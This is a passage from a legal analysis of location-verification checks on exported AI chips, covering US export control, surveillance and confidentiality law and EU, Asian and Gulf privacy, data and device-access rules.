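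The Stored Communications Act may limit what a company can tell BIS about its customers. A firm that sells computing or storage to the public generally cannot give the government a customer's records without the customer's consent or legal process. BIS could subpoena names, addresses and payment details, but more detailed records usually require a court order. A cloud company could therefore report the location of its own chips more freely than the identity of the customers renting them. If Nvidia's location service counts as a computing service offered to the public, the same restriction might cover its logs of customers' chips.

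### Whether the chip is a tracking device

Section 3117 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011) defines a tracking device as one that "permits the tracking of the movement of a person or object". A chip that answers regular pings seems to meet that definition, because a sudden change in its replies could show that someone had moved it.

The "tracking device" label has little effect on routine checks, because the section neither bans such devices nor requires a warrant for them. It lets a court that can authorize installing a tracking device also authorize its use outside the court's territory. If BIS agents wanted a warrant to install tracking software on one suspect's server, they would have to consider the federal rules for tracking warrants. *Losing Track of the Tracking Device Statute* (Smith, 2019) reports that these rules require probable cause, allow 10 days for installation and limit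 monitoring to 45 days.

Courts disagree about whether software can be a tracking device. The First Circuit's *United States v. Ackies* (2019) held that a drug suspect's phones were not tracking devices. The court read "installation" to mean physically placing equipment, and said software was not a device. Smith considers this reading arbitrary, since people install software all the time. At least 19 trial court decisions accepted that a tracking warrant could cover software the FBI used to identify visitors to a child abuse site, according to Stanford CIS (2020), a research center on internet law. Under *Ackies*, a location circuit built into a chip would have a better chance of counting as a tracking device than a later firmware update.

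A company might want its chips to count as tracking devices. The definition of "electronic communication" excludes signals from a tracking device, and the pen register law uses the same definition. A designer accused of illegally logging a chip's replies could argue that they came from a tracking device and so fell outside the ban.

### California's 1,850-foot circle

California's consumer privacy law gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", which is device data that a business uses, or intends to use, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet. Consumers, defined as California residents, can tell a business to limit its use of this data.

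The radius is about 564 meters, so the circle covers roughly one square kilometer. IAPS expected pings to be precise to about 10 km at best. If that figure is a radius, the resulting circle is about 314 times as large. CSET's 20-mile figure would make it more than 3,000 times as large. A ping result alone is far too coarse to be precise geolocation, but a network address that leads to a particular office, or an inspector's photograph with GPS coordinates, might be accurate enough.

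The data must also locate a person, which a server's position seldom does, and few people at a foreign data center are California residents. A Californian working temporarily in Singapore with a powerful AI workstation would be a rare exception. California's law also protects ordinary personal information about employees and business contacts, including their names and photographs, so it may apply to inspection files. But it does not prevent a company from complying with federal law, so the company would have a strong defense if Commerce required the check.

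Other states' laws would add little. Virginia's law defines precise location data using a radius of 1,750 feet and does not count people acting in a business or employment role as consumers. State laws would matter more if BIS or a chip designer used the same mechanism on chips inside the United States, especially in someone's home.

### What BIS must keep secret

A data center operator may care more about business secrecy than about anyone's privacy. A list of its chips shows how much computing power it can sell, and a series of lists shows how quickly it is growing. A rival bidding for the same customer could estimate the operator's spare capacity, and a supplier could see how badly it needed more chips. The exact site would also be useful to thieves and saboteurs. An operator that has announced the address and size of its data center can't credibly call those facts secret, but it may still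 keep later deliveries secret.

ECRA gives these records fairly strong protection from public disclosure. It requires the government to withhold information it obtains through licensing, reporting, recordkeeping or enforcement (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)). A location record that BIS required an exporter to submit would be covered. The Secretary of Commerce can release it only after finding that release is in the national interest.

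Other parts of the government can see much more. BIS must give relevant information to agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it with others case by case. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interprets an earlier confidentiality rule as limiting disclosure to the public but not preventing sharing with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can also demand the records, but the committee cannot publish confidential submissions unless its full membership decides that withholding them is against the national interest.

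So ECRA would not reassure a foreign operator worried mainly about US intelligence, although BIS would have less to share if companies kept the routine data themselves.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records, has two relevant exemptions. One covers records that another statute, such as ECRA, protects from disclosure. The other covers confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Chip counts and unpublished sites should often pass that test, so they would probably have some protection even if a court read ECRA narrowly.

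The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business information without legal authority. It covers trade secrets and other business information, including companies' operations and confidential statistics. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine, or both, as well as dismissal.

Stopping a disclosure in advance may be harder. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act but could challenge a planned disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act. Because ECRA is exempt from the latter, an operator might have to bring an *ultra vires* claim, arguing that the agency had exceeded its legal authority. The duty of secrecy in section 4820(h) is specific enough to make such a claim plausible.

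### Whether a private verifier has the same duties

If a certified third party ran the ping servers, as CSET proposes, the Trade Secrets Act would usually not apply to its staff. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Justice Department guide for prosecutors. The statute also covers a few other groups, including private employees assigned to an agency under a formal exchange program, but not contractors in general.

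ECRA's secrecy rule also might not protect all of a verifier's records. It protects information "obtained under" the statute, which most naturally means information the government has received. If a verifier recorded 50,000 routine pings and sent BIS three suspicious results, the rule would cover the three in BIS's files but might not cover the rest. The June version of the Chip Security Act would have extended ECRA's protection to what Commerce collected, which would have left the same gap for records the verifier kept.

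The chip's owner would have to rely mainly on a confidentiality agreement and trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, it could sue a verifier that leaked its chip inventory in breach of a duty of secrecy. The owner would have to prove that the inventory was valuable because it was secret and that the owner had taken reasonable steps to protect it. But it could not use the Act against a verifier's employee for reporting suspected smuggling to BIS, because the Act protects individuals who confidentially disclose trade secrets to officials solely to report a suspected crime.

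## Whether a chip's location is personal data under foreign privacy law

The location of an exported AI chip is usually not personal data, because companies own most of these chips and the main privacy laws of the European Union, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates cover only information about individuals. These laws do apply when a location record can be linked to a person, such as a consultant who owns a server or an employee whose account name appears in a log. There are no rulings on chips, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other serial numbers and network addresses.

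### How the EU defines personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company. The definition lists names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers as things that can identify someone. A ping record may contain all of these except a name, but it is personal data only if they can be used to identify a person.

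The closest comparison to a chip's serial number is a truck's identification number. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), German parts wholesalers wanted a Swedish truck maker to give them its vehicles' identification numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that such a number is not personal data in itself but becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a particular person, such as through a registration certificate naming the owner. If the manufacturer gives the number to someone who can make that link, the number is indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too, even if it could not identify anyone from the number alone. But the court indicated that the number is not personal data for the manufacturer when the vehicle does not belong to a natural person. Chips have no registration certificates,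 but a chip registry like the one IAPS describes could create the same link.

A network address can be personal data even for an organization that cannot identify the user on its own. In the CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), Patrick Breyer objected to the German government storing the dynamic addresses of visitors to its websites, which changed with each connection. The government could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held that the address was personal data for the government if the government had legal means of getting the visitor's name. It noted that after a cyberattack the government could apparently ask the competent authority to obtain the provider's records. The address would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification or if finding the name took disproportionate effort.

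A chip designer that receives a reply from a home broadband connection in Germany may have no such legal means. Unlike a cyberattack, breaking the terms of a US export license may not be a crime in Germany unless it also breaches German or EU export rules. But the designer may not need the internet provider's help, because its own sales or support records may name the owner.

The court returned to the question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle data, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors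 that Deloitte might receive their comments.

The CJEU held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who has it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify people by comparing the comments with other information. They remained personal data for the SRB, so when the SRB collected them, it had to tell people who else might receive them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court reads that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

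Another part of the ruling, more relevant to chip checks, applies the CJEU's reasoning from *Scania* to coded data. If a recipient that cannot identify anyone from the data passes it to someone who can, that transfer involves personal data.

If a designer gives an independent verifier a list of coded chip numbers but no customer names, the verifier may be able to run the pings without handling personal data. But it discloses personal data if it sends a failed result to BIS, which can match the chip with a named individual on a license application. The designer handles personal data throughout and should tell the individual about the verifier.

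### Three location records

Suppose a German cloud company owns 5,000 controlled chips in Frankfurt, and a ping log shows that one of them replied at 9 a.m. on Monday from a network address registered to the company. The record concerns only the company, and the internet provider could link the address only to the company. The GDPR does not protect companies' data as such, so it does not cover this record. The position is less clear for a firm named after its owner, because the CJEU accepted in *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) that a company can claim data protection rights to the extent that its official name identifies a person.

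If the server is registered to a sole trader, however, who is not legally separate from the business, the chip's location is personal data for anyone who can match the chip with the registration. The same is probably true of a server that a university owns but has registered to a named researcher, since the record shows where that researcher's equipment is and when it was running.

The GDPR covers the record even if the location is imprecise because, unlike California's law, the GDPR sets no minimum precision. "Somewhere within 100 km of Munich" is still information about the sole trader, although it is less sensitive than a street address.

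In a third case, an administrator at the Frankfurt company logs in to approve each check, and the system stores the administrator's account name, network address and login time. These details are personal data about the administrator, even though the chip belongs to a company. The CJEU confirmed in a Czech case in April 2025 that the names, signatures and contact details of people who act for companies are personal data, even when they are disclosed only to show who represented the company. A shared account called "operations" might not identify anyone by its name alone, but the employer can often tell from shift records who was using it.

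If the company can separate the administrator's login from the other entries, the login does not make those entries personal data. An inspection file is harder to keep outside the GDPR because its evidence includes the staff's names, credentials and photographs.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has tried to narrow the definition of personal data but has not yet succeeded. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would no longer be personal for a company merely because someone else, including a later recipient, could identify the person it concerned. The change for later recipients would have helped the verifier that sends coded results to BIS, because it would have reversed *EDPS v SRB* on that point.

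In a joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPS considered it inconsistent with the court's rulings. The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 also keeps the existing definition, and adds standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

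An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, shows what those additions might involve. It would move the test of which means of identification are "reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. It would also have the EDPB set criteria for when coding prevents anyone but the original holder from identifying people. These changes would give a chip verifier clearer guidance without changing the basic test.

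The European Parliament is expected to agree on its own position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition of personal data (Tar 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Companies should therefore plan on the current definition.

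### A legal basis for the check

If a location record is personal data, the GDPR applies to companies that handle it in connection with an office in the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. It would probably apply to a large chip designer with European subsidiaries.

The company then needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The most obvious is a legal obligation to make the check, but under Article 6(3) the obligation must come from EU or member state law. The truck maker in *Scania* could rely on this basis because an EU regulation required it to provide the numbers. A US rule requiring chip checks would not qualify unless an international agreement gave it legal force in the EU.

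Consent is a possible legal basis but an unreliable one. An employee may not feel free to refuse an employer, and the EDPB, in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), considers consent usually inappropriate where the processing is connected with government powers. A company might also argue that the check is necessary for its contract with a sole trader, but that basis covers only what the contract objectively requires, and the EDPB rules it out for answering a foreign authority's demand.

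That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the company to show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's rights do not outweigh the interest. EU privacy regulators considered a similar question in 2006 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that made listed companies set up channels for reporting accounting fraud. The regulators refused to treat the US requirement as a legal obligation under EU data protection law, because that would have made it easy for foreign laws to override EU rules. But they accepted that companies could have a legitimate interest in running the channels.

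A chip exporter could make the same argument, since it risks heavy penalties and the loss of its export licenses if it does not comply. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a private company generally cannot claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to prevent or detect crimes if this is unrelated to its business. The exporter would answer that following export rules is part of the business of selling controlled chips. This argument is stronger than Meta's, but no court has tested it for chips.

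The argument is stronger for the check itself than for keeping a large archive of results. The EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a basis for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a summary of the EDPB's guidelines by the consultancy 2B Advice, adds that companies may not use this basis to store data in case an investigator wants it later.

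For the sole trader near Munich, a weekly ping would probably pass the balancing test if the seller had explained it before the sale, because the ping locates the server only to within a wide area and reveals nothing about what it is computing. Publishing the owner's name or keeping years of exact network addresses would be much harder to justify. The trader could also object to the processing, and the company would then have to stop unless it showed compelling reasons to continue.

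### Purpose and data minimization

Even with a legal basis for processing personal data, a company must limit the data to what it needs. The CJEU applied a similar test in *Scania* and accepted the use of vehicle numbers because nothing in the case file suggested that a less intrusive method would work as well. A chip's identifier would pass for the same reason, since a location check is useless unless it establishes which chip responded.

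Other parts of the record are harder to justify. The landmark server needs a network address to exchange messages with the chip, but the company may not need to keep the address after calculating the distance. The company seldom needs the name of the administrator who was on duty. An inspector may need to confirm a technician's identity, but usually does not need a photograph of the technician's face to prove that a server is in its rack.

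Unlike the US hacking law, the GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose. If Nvidia used personal data from fault diagnosis to look for smuggled chips, it would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one or find another justification. Telling customers about both purposes from the start would be safer.

### Orders from US authorities

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases. If BIS wrote to the Frankfurt company demanding the names of everyone who has approved a location check, the letter would not be binding in Germany by itself, whatever penalties BIS threatened.

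The company might still be allowed to answer. Under the EDPB's two-step test, it needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a permitted way of sending the data abroad. If a treaty provides for cooperation between the two governments in that area, the company should generally refer the request to its own country's authorities.

Most chip checks would probably fall outside Article 48 of the GDPR, because the bills before Congress place the main duty on exporters. Under the EDPB's reading, Article 48 would not apply if BIS asked Nvidia in California for data and Nvidia then asked its German subsidiary for it. The subsidiary's disclosure to its parent would still be a transfer that must meet the GDPR's other requirements. If the log records only a company's chips, it contains no personal data, so Article 48 does not apply.

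### Sending records to the United States

The easiest way to send personal data to a US company is through the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. In July 2023, the European Commission decided that US companies provide adequate protection if they join the framework and publicly commit to its principles. Companies register with the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. BIS cannot join because the framework is for companies.

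A designer that has joined the framework could therefore receive a sole trader's ping results from Germany, provided it also had a legal basis for collecting them. The framework lets participants depart from its principles as far as necessary to meet law enforcement and national security requirements, so it would not necessarily stop the designer from later giving BIS a record that US law required.

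In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, who appealed to the CJEU the next month. The General Court judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, before the US privacy oversight board that the decision partly relied on lost its quorum in January 2025. The CJEU struck down both of the framework's predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, so a company would be unwise to build a long-running system on the framework alone.

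The usual alternative is a set of standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. A European data center and a US designer can sign them, but must consider whether US law would prevent the designer from complying. Sending data directly to BIS is harder. The GDPR permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but only if EU or member state law recognizes the interest. Another exception, for a company's compelling interests, excludes repetitive transfers, so it would not cover a weekly feed.

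### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

The personal data laws of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE would also not apply to most pings of company-owned chips, but they differ from the GDPR when a person is involved. Malaysia amended its Personal Data Protection Act in 2024, and the last of the changes took effect in June 2025. Singapore passed its act of the same name in 2012 and made major amendments in 2020. The UAE's federal law took effect in January 2022, but it leaves many details to implementing regulations that the government had not issued by late 2025.

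| | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be identifiable | A person identifiable from the data and other information the company holds, in connection with a commercial transaction | An individual identifiable from the data and other information the company has or is likely to get | A person identifiable directly or indirectly, including by location |
| Processing without consent | For a contract, a legal obligation and some other reasons; no general legitimate interests basis | Allowed for legitimate interests after an assessment, among other exceptions | For a contract, duties under UAE law and some other reasons; no general legitimate interests basis |
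| Sending data abroad | To places with similar law or equivalent protection, or under exceptions such as consent and due diligence | If the recipient must provide comparable protection | To places with adequate protection, or under exceptions such as a suitable contract or express consent |
| Government exemption | Federal and state governments | Public agencies | Government data and authorities, and data held by security and judicial bodies |

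Malaysia's definition is narrower than the EU's because it counts other information that helps identify a person only if the company already has it. Read literally, the definition would exclude the name that an internet provider could match to a network address in a case like *Breyer*. A chip designer with a customer list could still identify a consultant in Johor who owned a server.

Malaysian law allows processing personal data without consent in order to meet a "legal obligation", and does not expressly require the obligation to come from Malaysian law. An exporter could argue that a US rule qualifies, but a Malaysian court might hesitate to let a foreign legislature create exceptions to a Malaysian statute. Getting the consultant's consent at the time of sale would be safer.

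Singapore is the easiest of the three countries for a system that records staff details. Most duties in its data protection act do not apply to business contact information, which includes a person's name, job title, work telephone number and work email address. An inspection file that names the technician who opened the server hall should therefore raise little legal difficulty. The exemption probably does not cover a photograph of the technician or a record of their shifts.

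In the UAE, the rules depend on where the operator is registered. Companies in the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market follow those zones' own data protection laws, which are closer to the GDPR and recognize legitimate interests as a basis for processing personal data. Under the federal law, a duty imposed by a US export rule does not justify processing personal data without consent. To report the location of a named researcher's server, an operator under that law would probably need the researcher's consent or a contract with the researcher that makes the reporting necessary.

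The government exemptions cover the host governments but not BIS. If Malaysia's trade ministry inspected a data center and collected the technicians' names, the Malaysian act would not apply to the ministry. That exemption would not cover a US company that collected the same names for BIS, or the Malaysian data center that provided them.

### The trade associations' privacy objection

TechNet's warning about other countries' strict data rules is a weak privacy-law objection to the most important checks, those on large data centers. These data centers belong to companies, and a log of their chips' identifiers, network addresses and estimated regions would generally contain no personal data under any of the four laws. A verifier could keep personal data out of the log by omitting staff accounts and individual owners.

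The objection is stronger for a system that covers every controlled chip, because some owners will be sole traders or researchers, and a central registry could link otherwise anonymous ping results to them. Privacy law is also relevant to inspections, even at the largest corporate sites, because people have to let the inspectors in and show them around.

Even when a chip's location is personal data, privacy law would usually regulate the check without forbidding it. Weekly location pings from a German sole trader's chip could probably continue with proper notice, limited records and a valid way of sending the results to the United States. Feeding the same results directly to BIS would be much harder to defend.

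TechNet's prediction that governments may object anyway is a better argument. They would be concerned about control over infrastructure on their territory, which privacy laws were not written to address. Some countries have separate rules on data from machines, and those rules can apply to a Frankfurt data center even if companies own every chip in it.

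## Foreign rules on machine data, device access and data transfer

Governments can regulate a location record even when it identifies nobody. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive restricts reading information from other people's devices, and the Data Act restricts what manufacturers do with the data their machines generate. A chip designer can meet most of the requirements of both laws by getting the data center's informed agreement, but a US export rule does not replace that agreement under either law. Vietnam, India and Saudi Arabia have data localization and secrecy laws that matter mainly for government and strategically important data centers. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these laws to a chip's location.

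### Reading information from a server in the EU

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires the consent of a "subscriber or user" before anyone stores information on their "terminal equipment" or gains access to information already there. Each member state applies the directive through its own statute. Germany implements Article 5(3) in section 25 of the TDDDG, which allows fines of up to €300,000.

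According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), the rule also covers non-personal data, including data the manufacturer put on the device. A chip's built-in identifier would therefore be covered.

EU law defines terminal equipment as equipment that sends, processes or receives information and has a direct or indirect link to a public telecommunications network. An AI server is a less obvious example, but it fits this definition even behind a firewall, because an indirect link is enough. The EDPB excludes devices that only relay messages, such as routers, but a server that signs a reply is the endpoint of the exchange. Several pieces of hardware can also form one terminal, so it should not matter that the identifier is in the AI chip and the network connection is elsewhere in the machine.

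The final guidelines, adopted in October 2024, made few changes to the draft, according to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule*. They extend the term to any device with a network interface, even if it is not currently connected, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Scope of ePrivacy Directive* (2024).

The EDPB applies the rule to companies' equipment because the directive protects companies' legitimate interests as well as people's private sphere. A chip designer could argue that AI servers fall outside the rule because they hold nothing private to individuals and the EDPB's examples are phones, laptops, cars, televisions and smart glasses. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could read the rule more narrowly. A designer planning to ping thousands of European servers should still assume that the rule applies. The main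 exception would be a data center on a truly private network, since the rule depends on a publicly available communications service.

For the rule to apply, the ping must also gain access to stored information. The round-trip time does not count, because the landmark server measures it. The signed reply probably does, because the server requests it and uses it to learn the chip's identity. The EDPB's guidelines treat instructing a device to generate information as storage, however briefly the information stays in memory. A designer would therefore have a weak defense in arguing that the secret key never leaves the chip and that the signature did not exist until the chip computed it. A firmware update that adds the location feature also stores information on the machine, so it may need consent too.

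### Consent to the check

Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company's consent has the same meaning as an individual's: it must be informed and freely given, and the company must be able to withdraw it. A data center operator could agree to weekly location pings when it buys its servers and withdraw consent a year later. The chip designer would then have to stop the pings in Europe, even if its US export license required them for three years. The designer could refuse to sell the operator more chips, but withholding security updates would make the original consent look less freely given. Consent would be more credible if the buyer could choose an on-site audit instead.

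Consent is not required if the access is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. This exemption probably covers the pings if a data center signs up for Nvidia's location service to track its own machines, but probably not if the data center accepts them only because the US government made them a condition of sale. ITI's distinction between a commercial service and a government mandate therefore has legal consequences in Europe.

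Consent is more complicated when hardware is rented. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a user may own or rent a terminal and that several users may share one. So if a cloud company leases a whole server to a bank for a year, the bank may count as a user whose consent is necessary. The chip designer has no contract with the bank and may not know that it exists.

The pending Digital Omnibus would not remove this problem. The Commission proposed moving part of the rule into the GDPR, but only for device access that involves individuals' personal data, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Access to a company's server would have stayed under the directive. The member states rejected the move in October 2026 and instead listed six purposes that need no consent, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital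 Omnibus talks* (2026).

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the technical security of the service or device as one of the six purposes. A location check would be hard to justify on that ground, because a smuggled server can be secure. An exemption for fraud prevention would have suited chip checks better, since diversion often starts with a false statement about the buyer. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) included one in June, but it is not among the purposes that Cornelißen lists for October. The Council's text would also give member states 24 months after the package takes effect to change their national laws.

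### Whether an AI server is a connected product

The EU Data Act gives users of connected machines rights over the data those machines generate. Its rules on connected products have applied since September 12, 2025 (Alston & Bird, 2025). They also cover manufacturers based outside the EU that sell in the EU.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a connected product as one that collects data about its own use or environment and can communicate that data. AI servers do this constantly, reporting temperatures, faults and workloads. But the definition excludes products whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data "on behalf of any party other than the user". The user is whoever owns the machine or has a temporary contractual right to use it.

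The result depends on who is using the server:

- A carmaker in Munich buys servers to train its own driving software. The carmaker is the user and the servers process data for it, so they are probably connected products.
- A cloud company owns the servers and sells computing time to hundreds of customers. It is the user, but the servers mainly work for others, so the exclusion probably applies. The Act's preamble gives servers operated "entirely on behalf of third parties" as an example of what its authors meant to leave out.
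- The cloud company leases one whole server to a drug developer. The drug developer now has a right to use that machine and may be a user itself, which could bring the server back under the Act.

The Act could therefore cover one machine but not an identical one in the next rack. A chip designer seldom knows how buyers will use their servers, so it would be safer to write its contracts as if the Act covered every server.

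Even for a connected product, the Act covers only some of the data. "Product data" is data generated by the product's use that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable. The preamble counts hardware status, position and timestamps as product data, but excludes information derived through additional investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. The signed reply and its timestamp look like product data, but an estimated region is harder to classify. Multiplying one travel time by the speed of light is not a complex algorithm, but combining replies to dozens of landmark servers with a model of network congestion might be. The designer could also argue that its own servers generated the timing data, not the product.

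### Contracts under the Data Act

Under Article 4(13) of the EU Data Act, a company holding non-personal product data may use it only "on the basis of a contract with the user". Nvidia often has no sales contract with the data center. A software license that the data center accepts when it installs the machines could serve as the required contract if it clearly described the location pings and their purpose.

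The company also may not use the data to learn about the user's finances, assets or operations in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position. A designer that also rented out computing power would have to keep its sales staff from seeing the ping logs, because the logs would reveal how much capacity its competitors had.

Article 4(14) is a more serious obstacle to reporting. The designer may not give non-personal product data to third parties, for commercial or non-commercial purposes, except to fulfill its contract with the user. BIS and independent verifiers are both third parties, so the contract would have to commit the designer to checking the chips and reporting suspected diversion. It is untested whether reporting to a foreign government can count as performing a customer contract. The data center faces no such restriction on its own data, so it could largely avoid the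 problem by reporting to BIS itself.

A contract clause may also fail if the seller imposes it, because Article 13 of the Act makes unfair data terms unenforceable when one company imposes them unilaterally on another. It presumes a term unfair if the term lets the stronger party use the other party's commercially sensitive data in a way that significantly harms that party. A term requiring a weekly ping that reports only a chip's identity and region would probably pass, but one allowing the seller to collect a full inventory and share it freely might not. Article 13 exempts terms that reflect mandatory EU law, but not terms that only a US mandate requires.

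In return, data centers could request the product data that the designer holds about their servers, and manufacturers must design products sold since September 12, 2026 so that users can easily access such data. A smuggler might request this data to study the checks. But the designer can protect its trade secrets, and in exceptional cases may refuse a request if disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage.

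The Omnibus could make it easier for companies to withhold trade secrets. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft from June, would let them do so where there is a high risk of a leak to entities under weaker foreign legal systems. The draft also covers EU companies under foreign control, so a chip designer might be able to withhold technical details from a Chinese-owned data center in Frankfurt. The designer would have to justify each refusal separately.

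### Foreign demands to cloud companies

Article 32 of the Data Act requires providers of data processing services to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where the access would conflict with EU or member state law. These providers include cloud companies but not ordinary chip designers.

Suppose BIS ordered a cloud company to report the location of all 5,000 of its chips in Frankfurt every week. As with orders for personal data under the GDPR, a German court could enforce this one only under an international agreement. Without one, and if obeying would risk a conflict with EU or German law, the company could comply only if the US legal system met three conditions:

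1. The order must give its reasons, show that it is proportionate and be specific, for example by naming a link to certain suspects.
2. A US court or tribunal must be able to review the company's objection.
3. That court or tribunal must be able to take account of the interests that European law protects.

A standing order for every chip would probably fail the first condition. The second and third are doubtful too, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. A subpoena about 50 servers linked to a named smuggler would have a much better chance.

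These conditions apply only where answering risks a conflict with another rule, such as a trade secret protection, a confidentiality promise or a security law. Otherwise, Article 32 does not forbid the company to answer. A company that thinks an order involves national security or defence must ask the responsible national authority for an opinion. If the authority does not reply within a month, the company may refuse the request.

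It is also uncertain how far Article 32 protects a cloud company's records about its own equipment. The drafters were mainly concerned with customers' data, and one paragraph requires the provider to warn the customer before handing data over, but the main prohibition is not limited to customers' data. BIS could most simply avoid the question by getting the records from a chip designer in California that already holds them lawfully.

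The Omnibus would merge an older law, the Data Governance Act, into the Data Act, extending this article to some other bodies, such as data intermediaries. In June 2026, the Council of the EU saw no need to mention national criminal law explicitly, because "national law" already includes it. Disclosing data in breach of a German criminal statute on business secrets would therefore conflict with national law under the existing wording. The European Parliament may still seek changes elsewhere in the Act. Its committees' draft report adds provisions on oversight, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

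### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers components sold separately, so it can apply to an AI chip as well as a complete server. Most of its requirements will apply to products placed on the EU market from December 11, 2027.

From that date, a product may process only data, "personal or other", that is necessary for its intended purpose. The GDPR has a similar rule for personal data, but this one would also cover the serial numbers of company-owned machines. A designer could list location verification as one of the chip's purposes, but would still have trouble justifying a mechanism that also collected details of what the chip was computing.

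The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity for security and to let users opt out of this recording. If a designer described its location check as security monitoring, a data center could argue that it had a right to turn the check off. The designer would do better to present the check openly as an export control feature.

The duty to report security problems started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send European authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. This would apply if someone used a weakness in the location mechanism to map a country's AI servers. The Act's security requirements may also cover landmark servers, because it treats a manufacturer's remote processing as part of the product if the product needs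 it for one of its functions. Breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not prohibit location checks, but it lets European regulators penalize badly designed ones. This partly addresses the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's worry about new vulnerabilities.

### Vietnam, India and Saudi Arabia

"Data localization" can mean a ban on sending data abroad, a requirement to keep a copy in the country, or a requirement to get approval before sending data out. Only a ban necessarily stops a location record from leaving the country.

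Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law required online service providers to store certain user data in Vietnam. Decree 53 of 2022 required them to keep it for at least 24 months and listed the data covered, including account names and the network addresses of users' latest logins. The decree does not forbid keeping another copy abroad. It applies to foreign companies only in ten types of service, and only after the authorities have found a violation and the company has failed to cooperate. A chip designer's location-checking ping service is therefore an unlikely target. A new cybersecurity law replaced the 2018 law in July 2026, so the details may change.

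Vietnam's Data Law, in force since July 2025, is more relevant because it also covers non-personal data. It restricts transfers of "important data", which could affect matters such as defense, security or the economy, and of "core data", which directly affects them. Companies must assess the risks before sending either kind abroad, and core data also needs official approval. The prime minister decides which categories of data count as important or core. An ordinary company's chip total probably would not qualify as either, but a map of the servers that run a national security system easily could.

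India's broadest rule is an April 2022 order from its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, that requires companies and data centers to keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". The order would cover a data center's own log of incoming pings. CERT-In later explained that companies could also store logs abroad if they could produce them within a reasonable time. The order therefore does not prevent a designer from receiving the ping results, and it may help BIS by preserving evidence.

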